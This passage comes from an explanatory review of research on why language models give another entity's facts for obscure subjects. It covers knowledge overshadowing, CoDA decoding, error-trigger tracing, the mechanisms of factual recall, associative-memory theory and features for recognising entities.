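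The artificial data are a second limitation. Each rare statement in these experiments has one wording, and nothing else in the training data supports it. In the Dubai and Istanbul questions, one event about a man moving to Paris has the answer Dubai, so a model can only memorise the answers. A real fact usually comes with other clues. For example, a North Korean singer's name might appear near mentions of songs, concerts and an orchestra, which could help a model connect the name with singing. The English tests have the same limitation because the researchers built them in the same way from invented facts.

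Zhang and colleagues also tried ordinary questions on OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text, Dolma, is public. When asked for outstanding male nurses, the model named several footballers and a woman. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Einstein. The team found that the common version of this second pattern was only about 1.6 times as frequent in Dolma as the rare one. Under the law, errors should be rare at that ratio. However, the team tried only five ordinary questions and did not measure error rates.

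*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* found no clear link between frequency and invented medical codes, so the pattern in random tokens may not appear everywhere. However, producing a code is different from recalling a fact about a person.

### Whether larger models do worse

The claim that frequent patterns overshadow rare details more in larger models seems to conflict with those models' better memory for rare facts. GPT-4, for example, recalled more of the rarest birthdays than GPT-3.5. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites work explaining why a model with limited capacity may store frequent knowledge before rare facts. If so, a larger model should have more room left for rare facts.

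Part of the answer is that *R* doesn't measure accuracy. A small model may respond to a rare prompt with something unrelated, which keeps *R* low, while a larger model gives the common answer, which raises it. The effect of size is also weaker than claimed. Within the Pythia family, whose members share a design, the average *R* in the 2024 experiments was 77.3% at 160 million parameters, 78.4% at 1.4 billion, and 82.1% at 2.8 billion. At *P* = 100, the smallest model had a higher rate than the largest. The averages of about 90% came from Llama-2 and Mistral, which differ from Pythia in much more than size.

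The timing of measurements may explain the rest. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called PhantomCircuit and used it to follow overshadowing through training. They trained Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on random tokens and measured *R* after each pass through the data. In many runs, *R* climbed to nearly 100% and later fell to zero. The larger models both started and stopped making these errors sooner, so a researcher would conclude that size makes overshadowing worse if they measured early, but might conclude the opposite if they measured late.

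### How attention changes during training

Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall through the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. At *P* = 5, five statements in every six are common, so at first most of the loss comes from them. The model therefore learns the common answers first and begins to give them to rare prompts too. Once it has learned the common statements, the rare ones account for a growing share of the remaining loss, and training begins to correct the model's answers to rare prompts.

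This account leads to a result that the logarithmic law doesn't predict. With the amount of data fixed, models recovered *faster* when *P* was higher. Out of 606 statements, 101 are rare at *P* = 5 but only 6 are rare at *P* = 100, so the model has fewer exceptions to learn. More data slowed recovery because it gave the model more exceptions to learn. The law also leaves out training length, which can determine whether there are any errors at all. Zhang and colleagues say they trained their models to convergence and still found many errors, and neither paper settles why their results differ.

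Large commercial models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so training may end before they recover many rare facts. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why overshadowing persists in finished models. The explanation is plausible, but they tested it only on small models and small datasets.

They also looked at attention heads, the units within each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Each prompt had five tokens, one of which was distinguishing, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give that token a weight of 0.2. As *R* fell, heads that gave it more than 0.2 appeared among the connections that mattered most for the answer, and some of these heads dropped out when *R* rose. In one model, a head in layer 5 paid close attention to the distinguishing token, and the right answer overtook the wrong one at that layer.

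These observations show that attention and errors change together, but not whether one causes the other. To test this more directly, the team removed less important connections from a model with 410 million parameters. For an invented sentence about "psionic wave emitters", this raised the probability of the right answer from 18% to 46% and lowered that of the wrong answer from 37% to 4%. The model therefore contained the right answer, and other connections had been suppressing it. However, the researchers kept the number of connections that most favoured the right answer, and they present only four cases.

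*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts reduced models' attention to the key entities in a question, whereas training on familiar facts strengthened it. Adding a few familiar facts late in training restored some of that attention and reduced factual errors.

### CoDA: strengthening the neglected word

If a model has learned the rare fact but neglects the word that identifies it, a program might recover the fact without further training. Zhang and colleagues designed a method called CoDA for this purpose. It changes decoding, the step in which a program chooses the next token from the model's probabilities, and it works as follows:

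1. Mask one token of the prompt, and run the model on both the original and the masked version.
2. For each version, keep only the candidate answers that are at least 1% as probable as the top candidate.
3. For each candidate on both lists, compute the logarithm of its probability with the original prompt divided by its probability with the masked one. Add up the negative values.
4. Add a bonus for any candidates that are on the original list but missing from the masked one. If the total is positive, treat the masked token as overshadowed. Otherwise, mask the next token and repeat.
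5. Score each candidate by how much the overshadowed token raises its probability, and choose the one with the highest score.

In the earlier example of the famous African researcher, Bengio had a probability of 0.30 and a score of about −0.1. Suppose Moustapha Cissé, a Senegalese researcher in machine learning, has a probability of 0.05 with the word "African" and 0.01 without it. His score is log(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6, so CoDA picks him even though Bengio's probability is six times as high. Without the 1% rule, CoDA could pick an absurd answer because the word "African" raised its probability from one in a billion to one in a million.

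Zhang and colleagues compared CoDA with ordinary decoding, which takes the most probable token, and with four other methods. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers from Llama-2-7B-chat:

| Test | Ordinary decoding | Best other method | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with an unusual ending (MemoTrap) | 28.8 | 34.7 | 41.9 |
| Passages with a replaced answer (NQ-Swap) | 8.5 | 19.2 | 26.8 |
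| Dates of invented events | 41.4 | 53.6 | 65.0 |
| Random tokens | 20.8 | 31.8 | 46.8 |

The largest gain was 27.9 points, for Mistral-7B on random tokens. The gains are substantial, but MemoTrap and NQ-Swap have little to do with obscure facts, because the prompt contains the answer. In MemoTrap, the model must finish a proverb with a word the prompt specifies, and in NQ-Swap, the prompt includes a passage that contradicts what the model has learned. On TriviaQA, which has ordinary trivia questions, CoDA raised accuracy only from 56.0% to 56.3%. It lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 42.7% to 41.2%.

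CoDA also has to find the suppressed word before it can help. If it masks "researcher" instead of "African", it will favour answers connected with research and may make Bengio more likely. Its warning system predicted errors with an accuracy of only 40.4% for the event dates and 28.7% for NQ-Swap with Llama-2, though asking the model whether it was confident scored just 0.6% and 3.8%. The standard version masks one token at a time, which works better for "singer" than for a condition of several words, such as "born in New York". Choosing the words with software that recognises names gave similar results.

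The two teams disagree about how to recognise a suppressed word. Huang and colleagues, who adapted the test, choose the word with the most negative sum in step 3. In CoDA, a strongly negative sum points to a word that the model is already using, because removing it makes the wrong answers much more likely. Without a reliable rule, CoDA can strengthen the wrong part of the question.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates "confabulations", which persist under any change to the prompt or decoding, from "semantic illusions", where the same model can answer an equivalent question correctly. Even with a perfect search, CoDA could help only with semantic illusions. If a model has never learned the name of any North Korean singer, giving more weight to "singer" won't supply one.

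### Tracing the words that trigger an error

CoDA looks for a word with too little influence. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, look for words with too much. They call any selection of tokens from a prompt, in their original order but with gaps allowed, a subsequence. Their score for the link between a subsequence and an output is

Ψ = log [ *p*(output appears | subsequence is in the prompt) / *p*(output appears) ]

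This is pointwise mutual information again, applied to a model's prompts and answers instead of names in documents. If "Elton John" appears in 1% of a model's answers overall and in 8% of its answers to prompts that contain "Lion King", then Ψ is log 8, or about 2.1.

In one example, OLMo-7B had to complete the name of a successful singer born in New York, starting from "El". Elvis Crespo would have been correct, but the model often wrote Elton John, who was born in England. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made Elton John a more likely answer. Elton John wrote songs for the film, and that association had more effect than the word "never".

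Sun and colleagues then propose that these scores add up:

log *p*(output | prompt) = log *p*(output) + the sum of Ψ over all subsequences of the prompt

A wrong answer wins if its total is higher than the right answer's. To simplify the comparison, the researchers assume that both answers are about equally common overall. This is unrealistic for a famous donor and an obscure subject, because the famous name has a higher probability before the prompt has any effect.

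The formula also requires the subsequences to be independent, both in general and among the prompts that produce the output. This can't be true, because every prompt that contains "Lion King" also contains "King". Adding the scores therefore counts the same evidence more than once. If "Lion King" makes Elton John 8 times as likely, "singer" twice as likely and "El" 10 times as likely, a starting probability of 1% becomes an impossible 160%. Sun and colleagues offer the formula as an intuition, not a rigorous account.

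When one wrong association is much stronger than the right one, a language model makes the same mistake confidently and repeatedly. The researchers classify overshadowing as this kind of error. When all the associations are weak, as with an unfamiliar person's birthplace, chance affects the answer more. Their analysis of training also agrees with that of Huang and colleagues. In a simplified model, a subsequence's effect on training is limited by its frequency multiplied by the remaining error in its predictions. A rare subsequence therefore has little effect even when the predictions for it are badly wrong.

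To find the trigger for an error, the tracing algorithm creates 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with others that the model represents similarly. It runs the model on each variant and records whether the wrong output appears. It then calculates Ψ for each token in the original prompt and keeps the 20 best. It extends each of these by one more token, scores the new combinations, and again keeps the 20 best, repeating until the scores stop improving. The algorithm uses this beam search because a prompt of only 20 tokens has more than a million subsequences, which would take far too long to check. Keeping 20 candidates also makes the search less likely to miss a combination whose first token looks unimportant alone.

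### The wrong paper from 2014

Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o, without web search, to summarise a paper and gave it only the paper's address on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work. The paper's number began with 1410, which stands for October 2014. GPT-4o instead summarised "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous paper on training neural networks. Adam was posted that December, and its number begins with 1412.

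The algorithm found a trigger of ten tokens, nearly all fragments of the address, including "xiv", "/pdf", "141" and "0". The researchers kept these tokens and replaced the rest of the prompt, including the last digits of the address. In one version the other tokens were random, and in another the address followed a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon. GPT-4o still named Adam in all four printed examples. One example is weaker evidence because its replacement text included "Published December 6, 2014", which may have suggested Adam by itself.

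This case closely resembles that of the North Korean singer. Thousands of papers share most of the address, and only the last few digits identify this one. Those digits had little effect, and the model gave Adam, a well-known paper from the same year. The researchers note that similar prompts can also produce other famous papers, so Adam is probably one of several common answers for an old machine-learning address.

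### How reliably the triggers work

Sun and colleagues ran a broader test on seven kinds of task, including writing code, finding references and writing biographies. They kept half of each prompt's tokens, replaced the others in four ways, and counted how often the same wrong output returned. With Llama-70B, it returned in 46.5% of cases when their algorithm chose which tokens to keep, and in 19.8% with the best of the older methods, which score each token's influence within a single prompt. With OLMo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%.

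The comparison somewhat favours the new algorithm, because it searches for triggers that work across many prompts, while the older methods do not. The researchers also selected the 100 prompts in each category whose errors recurred most often, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary errors. Some outputs are likely whatever the trigger. When Llama-70B wrongly listed Neptune among the planets whose names contain the letter L, the trigger was "planets", "contains" and "letter", but almost any request to list planets will produce Neptune. In that category of counting questions, the algorithm scored 86.8%, and even a simple attention-based method scored 58.4%.

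Biographies are the most relevant case for obscure people, and on them Llama-70B repeated the error only 29% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the replacement text. It was 48% when a small language model filled the gaps, but only 7.6% when ChatGPT wrote a new sentence around the trigger. In one example, OLMo-7B wrongly described Marie Alexandrine Becker as born in France, and the algorithm traced the error to "bio", "Marie" and "rine". When given the name Marie Perrineau instead, the model again gave France as the birthplace. It seems to have defaulted to France because the names sounded French, without taking the birthplace from any particular person.

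Sun and colleagues also compared OLMo-7B's errors with Dolma. For each trigger, they calculated what share of the documents containing it also contained the wrong output. This share correlated strongly (0.72) with how often the trigger reproduced the error, which extends the earlier findings on co-occurrence from names to arbitrary combinations of words. But neither measure corrects for how common the output is. Neptune appears in many documents about planets and in many answers about planets, which raises both numbers even if the trigger has no special effect. Comparing Ψ in the model with the same ratio in Dolma would remove much of this problem.

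## How a model recalls a fact, and where another entity's fact can enter

The "psionic wave emitters" case suggested that a model can store a fact and still favour a wrong answer. Explaining how requires tracing recall through the model's layers. Most studies of recall use only prompts that the model answers correctly, so the account of how wrong answers arise is partly inference.

Besides its attention heads, each layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's hidden state separately. Both parts add their output to the hidden state, so the hidden state after the last layer includes the sum of every layer's output.

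### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". The models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. The researchers used about 1,200 prompts for each model and described three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLPs add many facts about the subject to the hidden state of its last token. A token can only draw on earlier tokens, so the model does this before it reaches the words "is owned by".
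2. Attention brings information about the relation to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last token use the relation to pick the matching attribute, "Apple", out of the subject's hidden state.

The researchers found the order of these steps by blocking attention over a few neighbouring layers at a time. When the last token could not attend to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in the prompt reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last token before the subject's attributes do.

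The team examined the subject's hidden state with the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from any layer into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 most probable tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten successive early MLPs cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same way cut it by less than 30%.

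A third set of experiments tested how the model extracts the answer. For 68% of the prompts given to GPT-2, in at least one layer, the top token in what attention added to the last position was the final answer. That figure fell to 30% when the last token could not attend to the subject. The right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so the attention heads selected it from many candidates.

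Another entity's facts can enter at the first step. In GPT-2's hidden state for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens under the logit lens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A head that extracts a country or a capital from that hidden state could therefore have two of each available, though the logit lens is only approximate and this is one example from a model that answered correctly. An error could also enter at the second step. If too little information about the relation reaches the last token, a head may extract a true but irrelevant attribute, such as Chicago for Obama's birthplace.

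### Skipped layers and backup routes

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (June 2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg called "simplistic and misleading" the view, which this account might suggest, that each fact sits in a particular layer. They examined the first of the three steps in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 correctly answered prompts for each model.

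One of their prompts was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first copied the hidden state of her name from one layer into all the higher layers. The earliest layer at which the model still answered "German" marked the point where it had finished processing the name. On average, this was around layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

They then looked for layers that were not needed to produce the answer. They ran the same prompt with Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and saved the hidden states of his name. Next, they passed Merkel's hidden state through only a few chosen layers and gave the layers in between the hidden states for Gates. If the model still answered "German", the layers in between were not needed. A search program repeated this, skipping as many layers as it could each time.

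The resulting routes used about five layers on average in LLaMA and seven in Qwen, so no single layer held the typical fact. In Qwen, 79% of the routes skipped at least one layer, compared with only 33% in LLaMA, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen much better.

When the researchers let the search continue into higher layers, they found a second working route for about 80% of the facts in LLaMA and 83% in Qwen. These backup routes were longer and ended around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of the prompts, the start of one route worked when joined to the end of the other. The researchers did not try every combination, so there may be many more routes.

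These experiments show that the backup routes can produce the answer when researchers force the model to use them, but not that the model normally uses them. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the routes may be remnants of training. If the routes do operate in normal use, another entity's attribute could enter in several places, and correcting one layer might not remove it. The redundancy could also protect the model when only one route goes wrong. Correct answers alone are not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

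The team also tried to decode each subject's full name from the hidden states along the main route, but succeeded for only 13% of names in LLaMA and 9% in Qwen. Recalling a fact about someone therefore does not seem to require a separate stage where the model works out the full name, and recognising a name may be partly separate from recalling facts.

The details of recall differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs matter most in GPT-type models, while attention matters more in the Qwen family. Even GPT-2 can reach an answer in more than one way. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) found attention heads in GPT-2 small that carry the subject itself, such as "France", to the last token, where a late MLP shifts the prediction from "France" to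 "Paris".

### The answer as a sum

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how these contributions combine. They used Pythia-2.8B and 106 prompts covering ten relations. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible token a score called a logit. Because each component adds its output to the same hidden state, the researchers could estimate how many points each one added to each answer's logit. They found four kinds of component:

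- *Subject heads* attend to the subject and add its attributes, whatever the question. One of them promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- *Relation heads* attend to the relation and add typical answers to it. For a question about a capital, they promote many capitals, and the choice hardly depends on the country.
- *Mixed heads* do both.
- *MLPs* at the last token mostly add typical answers to the relation, without favouring the right one.

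Most of these components cannot determine the right answer alone. The model usually gets the answer right because both the subject and the relation support it. When the question is which country the Colosseum is in, Rome fits the subject and Spain fits the relation, but Italy fits both.

A wrong answer can win in the same way if it has enough support. Take Edda Korvin, the invented soil chemist who works at Tromsø and has a well-known co-author at Harvard. The following logit contributions are also invented:

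| Component | Tromsø | Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Relation heads | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| MLPs | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The subject heads add more to Tromsø than to Harvard, by two to one. But Harvard has the higher total because it is a very common answer to questions about where an academic works. A lead of one point makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely. If the model had stored nothing about Korvin, the subject heads would add almost nothing, and the usual answer would lead by a wide margin. That would fit the finding by Cheang and colleagues that most errors about the least popular subjects hardly depend on the subject.

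Pythia's rankings show some of this competition. For "Alan Turing is a professor at the university of", it ranked Manchester first, then Cambridge, where he had been a fellow, then Edinburgh. For Stephen Hawking, it ranked Cambridge first, then Edinburgh, then Manchester. Edinburgh ranked highly for both men though neither is known for working there, so it may have been a default answer for British scientists.

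Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten, and it usually came first. They therefore showed that the components that support right answers also support wrong ones, but not that their combined effect produces substitution errors. The dataset was also small and a little carelessly made. One prompt is about where Charles Darwin was a professor, though he never was one. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, which might reduce the influence of default answers.

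According to a remark in the paper's appendix, heads that handle several kinds of attribute generally add more to the scores of common attributes than to those of uncommon ones. This would favor a famous donor's attributes, but the researchers did not measure by how much.

Frequency can also affect the result after the model has found the answer. Lv and colleagues found that the final layer of several models lowers the score of the right answer and raises the scores of frequent tokens. When they removed this effect in the smallest GPT-2, the average probability of the right capital rose from 5.5% to 25.9%. But the favoured tokens were words such as "and" and "a", so this effect would not by itself make a model answer "Harvard" instead of "Tromsø".

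### Many facts in one matrix

The additive account explains how contributions combine, but not why a component would return another entity's attribute. One possible reason is that the model stores many facts in the same parameters. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) treats a model's weight matrices, the grids of parameters that transform hidden states, as associative memories. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) analyses when such a memory returns the wrong answer.

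In their model, every subject has a key, which is a list of *d* numbers, and every answer has a list of its own. The memory stores a fact by adding a small matrix that converts the subject's key into the answer. It adds all of these matrices together:

*W* = the sum over all facts of strength × answer × keyᵀ

To recall a fact, the memory multiplies *W* by the subject's key and chooses the answer that best matches the result. If the lists for different answers do not overlap, each answer's score is

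score = the sum over all facts with that answer of strength × overlap with the subject's key

The overlap measures how similar two keys are. With keys of length 1, it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. If all keys were perpendicular, each subject would retrieve only its own fact. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) assumes perpendicular keys. It divides facts into tiers, from the capital of France to the boiling point of thulium, and can describe a model learning the rare ones slowly. Because of its assumption, it can't describe one subject retrieving another's fact through similar keys.

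If each key is a list of *d* numbers, at most *d* keys can be perpendicular to one another, so with perpendicular keys a model such as Llama-2-7B, whose hidden states contain 4,096 numbers, could store only 4,096 facts per matrix. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that random keys, which overlap slightly, raise the limit to about *d*² facts, apart from logarithmic factors. For 4,096 numbers, *d*² is nearly 17 million. Storing that many facts therefore requires some overlap between keys.

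### A rare fact against a famous one

Suppose a memory contains just two facts. The first, that Korvin works at Tromsø, has a strength of 1. The second, that her co-author works at Harvard, has a strength of 10. Their keys overlap by 0.2, perhaps because the two names often appear in the same texts. These numbers are made up for illustration.

| Subject of the question | Tromsø's score | Harvard's score | Answer |
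|---|---|---|---|
| Korvin | 1 × 1 = 1 | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | Harvard |
| Korvin, after raising her fact's strength to 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | Tromsø |
| Co-author, with Korvin's fact at strength 1 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Harvard |

Korvin's key matches her own fact perfectly and the co-author's only slightly, but the famous fact is strong enough to outweigh hers anyway. Raising her fact's strength to 3 reverses the result. The last row shows why the obscure person can receive the famous person's attribute, while the reverse almost never happens.

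The model recalls Korvin's fact whenever that fact's strength exceeds the famous fact's strength times the overlap between their keys. Separating the keys would therefore fix the error, and so would strengthening Korvin's fact. If Korvin's fact had strength 1 and the famous fact had strength 10, any overlap below 0.1 would give the right answer.

An overlap of 0.2 is large, since two random keys of 4,096 numbers typically overlap by about 0.016. At that level, a famous fact would have to be more than 60 times as strong as the rare one to outweigh it. If real models mix up facts in this way, the keys probably overlap because the entities have something in common, such as a name, a field or a set of documents.

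Several obscure people can together act as the donor. If Korvin had ten obscure colleagues at Harvard, each with a fact of strength 1 and a key that overlapped hers by 0.2, Harvard would again score 2. The theorem by Cabannes and colleagues accounts for this by adding up the squared strengths of all facts that share an answer. Roughly, recall is at risk when *d* × (the fact's strength)² is smaller than this total for the most competitive answer. Suppose 100,000 facts of equal strength have the answer "New York City". With *d* = 4,096, a fact of the same strength with a different answer would often lose even if all the keys were random, because many tiny overlaps can add up to a large one. This is a mechanism for the usual-answer route that needs no famous donor.

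MLPs may reduce the interference. In a construction by Nichani and colleagues, an MLP raises the overlap to a power before multiplying it by the strength. If the power is 2, the co-author's fact scores 10 × 0.2² = 0.4, and Korvin's fact scores higher, at 1. Squaring would not help if two people's keys were nearly identical, since an overlap of 0.9 would still give the famous fact a score of 8.1. The required width of the MLP also grows very quickly with the power.

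### How training sets the strengths

A famous fact's strength grows more slowly than the number of training examples that contain it. Each new example strengthens the fact in proportion to the probability the model still gives to other answers, so a fact the model already predicts well gains very little. Cabannes and colleagues give an approximate formula for this. With five possible answers and a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 1, the strength is 0.8 after one example, 3.6 after 10, 6.2 after 100 and 8.5 after 1,000, so a thousand times as many examples make the fact only about ten times as strong.

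The strength here grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples. This resembles the logarithmic law of knowledge overshadowing, though neither paper derives one from the other. With a very small learning rate, the strengths stay closer to the raw frequencies, which is worse for rare facts. A large learning rate stores rare facts better but can erase older ones when the memory is nearly full.

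When a memory is too small to hold every fact, storing each one with a strength proportional to its frequency is inefficient. Cabannes and colleagues considered data in which the frequency of a fact falls with the square of its rank, so the tenth most common fact is a hundred times rarer than the first. If strength is proportional to frequency, halving the error requires a *d* about 16 times as large. If the memory instead stores only the most frequent facts, all at equal strength, doubling *d* is enough. The memory is therefore most accurate overall when it leaves out the rarest facts.

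Early in training, models also learn to use the relation before the subject. Nichani and colleagues trained a very small model on 16 subjects and four relations, with eight possible answers per relation. Before it learned the individual facts, the model spread its probability over the answers that suited the relation, whatever the subject. If asked for the capital of France, a model at this stage would name the capital of a random country. Further training removed these errors.

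In their proof of this result, all facts are equally frequent, so fame plays no part. The relation has the advantage because each relation word occurs with many subjects, so it appears far more often than any one subject.

### Which parts have evidence from real models

Researchers have observed several parts of this picture in trained models. Geva and colleagues examined the parameters of the attention heads in GPT-2 and GPT-J. In 30% and 39%, respectively, of the cases in which attention extracted the answer, at least one head's parameters directly linked a token of the subject's name to that answer. Some heads contained hundreds of such links, as one would expect if a matrix stores many facts together. The work on Pythia measured how separate contributions add up, and the studies of training data showed that models recall frequent facts more accurately.

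The competition in the Korvin example is still a hypothesis. None of these studies measured the strengths of a rare fact and a famous one, or the overlap between two real people's keys. A direct test would change only that overlap and check whether the borrowed answer disappeared. Nichani and colleagues say that how far larger models use such memories is an open question. A real model also passes each name through many layers, and the backup routes that Hochman and colleagues found suggest that no single matrix determines the outcome.

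### Absent and outcompeted facts

A model may answer wrongly because it never stored the fact or stored it too weakly. In the example, if Korvin's fact has a strength of 0, Tromsø scores 0 and Harvard scores 2. If it has a strength of 1, the scores are 1 and 2. The model answers "Harvard" in both cases, so the answer alone cannot show whether the fact was absent or stored too weakly.

Better prompts and methods such as CoDA can help only with outcompeted facts. An absent fact has to come from a document or from further training. Without either, the model should say it doesn't know.

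The simplest test is to ask the same question in different words. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, collected facts that Llama-2-7B-chat got right with one wording and wrong with another. When the prompt was "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", the model correctly answered mathematics. When the prompt was "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", its answer was that this was not clear from the biographical information.

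They then used the logit lens to check whether the right answer had ranked first in any of the model's 32 layers. It had in 31% of the failures and 78% of the successes, and it had reached the top five in 57% of the failures and 93% of the successes. In most failures, then, the right answer never ranked first, so the model had not clearly retrieved it and later rejected it. It often came close, as an outcompeted fact might. In a minority of failures, it ranked first and then lost its place, partly because MLPs near the end of the network lowered its score.

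Jiang and colleagues computed these percentages by taking, for each relation, the single layer at which the right answer ranked first most often, then averaging over relations. The share of failures in which it ranked first in *some* layer could therefore be higher than 31%. The failures also include vague and irrelevant replies, and only about half of a hand-checked sample named a wrong entity. The sample showed no clear link between the subject's popularity and the kind of error, so these results provide little evidence about famous donors in particular.

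Later in 2024, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, found errors about known facts in three other models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each question six times, once taking the most probable answer and five times sampling at random. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as absent if none were. They did not repeat the layer-by-layer measurement.

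When they then changed the prompt for the known facts, between 4% and 24% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the change. The rate was highest when the prompt contained three false answers to other questions. But even when the prompt told the model to be entirely factual, 4% to 12% of the answers became wrong. Mistral-7B, for example, changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific, where most famous ocean trenches are. The instruction may not have caused these errors, because this prompt also gave the model one worked example instead of three.

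Simhi and colleagues next added an instruction to give factual and precise answers "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors about known facts, but only 1% to 3% of the errors about absent ones. Part of this gap is expected, because the researchers had selected the known-fact errors from questions the model answered correctly under another prompt. Almost any new wording would therefore have restored some of the right answers, and other wordings did work just as well.

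A right answer under one wording is good evidence that the model has stored something useful, although a lucky guess or a name-based shortcut could also produce it. Repeated wrong answers are weaker evidence that a fact is absent. In the Korvin example, with scores of 1 and 2, the most probable answer is always Harvard. At the sampling settings that Simhi and colleagues used, each random sample would have about a 12% chance of naming Tromsø. All six answers would then be wrong in about 53% of runs, and the test would label a stored fact as absent.

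## Recognising a name without knowing the facts

A model that has not stored a fact can still avoid a false answer by responding "I don't know". Whether it does so seems to depend partly on whether it recognises the name in the question. But a model can recognise a person's name without having stored a particular fact about them.

A model can recognise a name without knowing the facts about its bearer because the name appears in training more often than any one fact. A model has 40 chances to learn that Edda Korvin, the invented soil chemist, exists, but at most six to learn that she works at Tromsø. When a name is completely unfamiliar, the lack of recognition can trigger a refusal, and when the name is Marie Curie, the model knows the right answer. Korvin's name may be just familiar enough to prevent a refusal even though the model doesn't know the right answer, so it can give someone else's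 facts instead.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the gap between recognising a name and knowing the facts in four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, using 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, separated the famous athletes from the invented ones almost perfectly in every model. It separated famous from obscure real athletes just as well, so it was not just detecting made-up names. Yet the smallest model got the main facts right in all five attempts for only 6 of the 42 famous athletes, while the largest did so for 33. The smaller models usually identified the person correctly but then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

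A model may also know one fact about someone and not another, so Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models an open question about each of 4,685 people, tools and other entities. They counted an entity as recognised if the model stated at least one specific, correct fact that the question did not give away. On average, 87% of the models recognised an open-source software project and 12% recognised a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Independent developers generally scored lower than the tools they had made. A biography of the wrong person scored zero, the same as a refusal, so the scores alone can't show how often models described the wrong person.

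### Sparse autoencoders

To find out how a model represents familiarity, researchers need to read its hidden states, and single numbers in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list:

hidden state ≈ constant + the sum over active features of strength × direction

Each feature has a fixed direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reconstruct hidden states accurately with few active features. The autoencoder used in Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reconstructs each hidden state of 2,048 numbers from 50 of 32,768 features. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) notes that the list of features is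 not guaranteed to be complete.

A feature that is active whenever a model declines to answer may not influence the refusal. To test whether it does, researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state as the model runs (called steering) and check whether the output changes.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Do I Know This Entity?* on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

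They scored each feature by the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown ones. A feature active for 90% of known players and 5% of unknown players would score 0.85 for players. To find features that worked for every type of entity, they ranked them by their lowest score across the four types. They also excluded features that were often active on random text.

The best features reacted to small changes in a name. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the known-entity feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-entity feature was active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", despite their close resemblance to the famous names.

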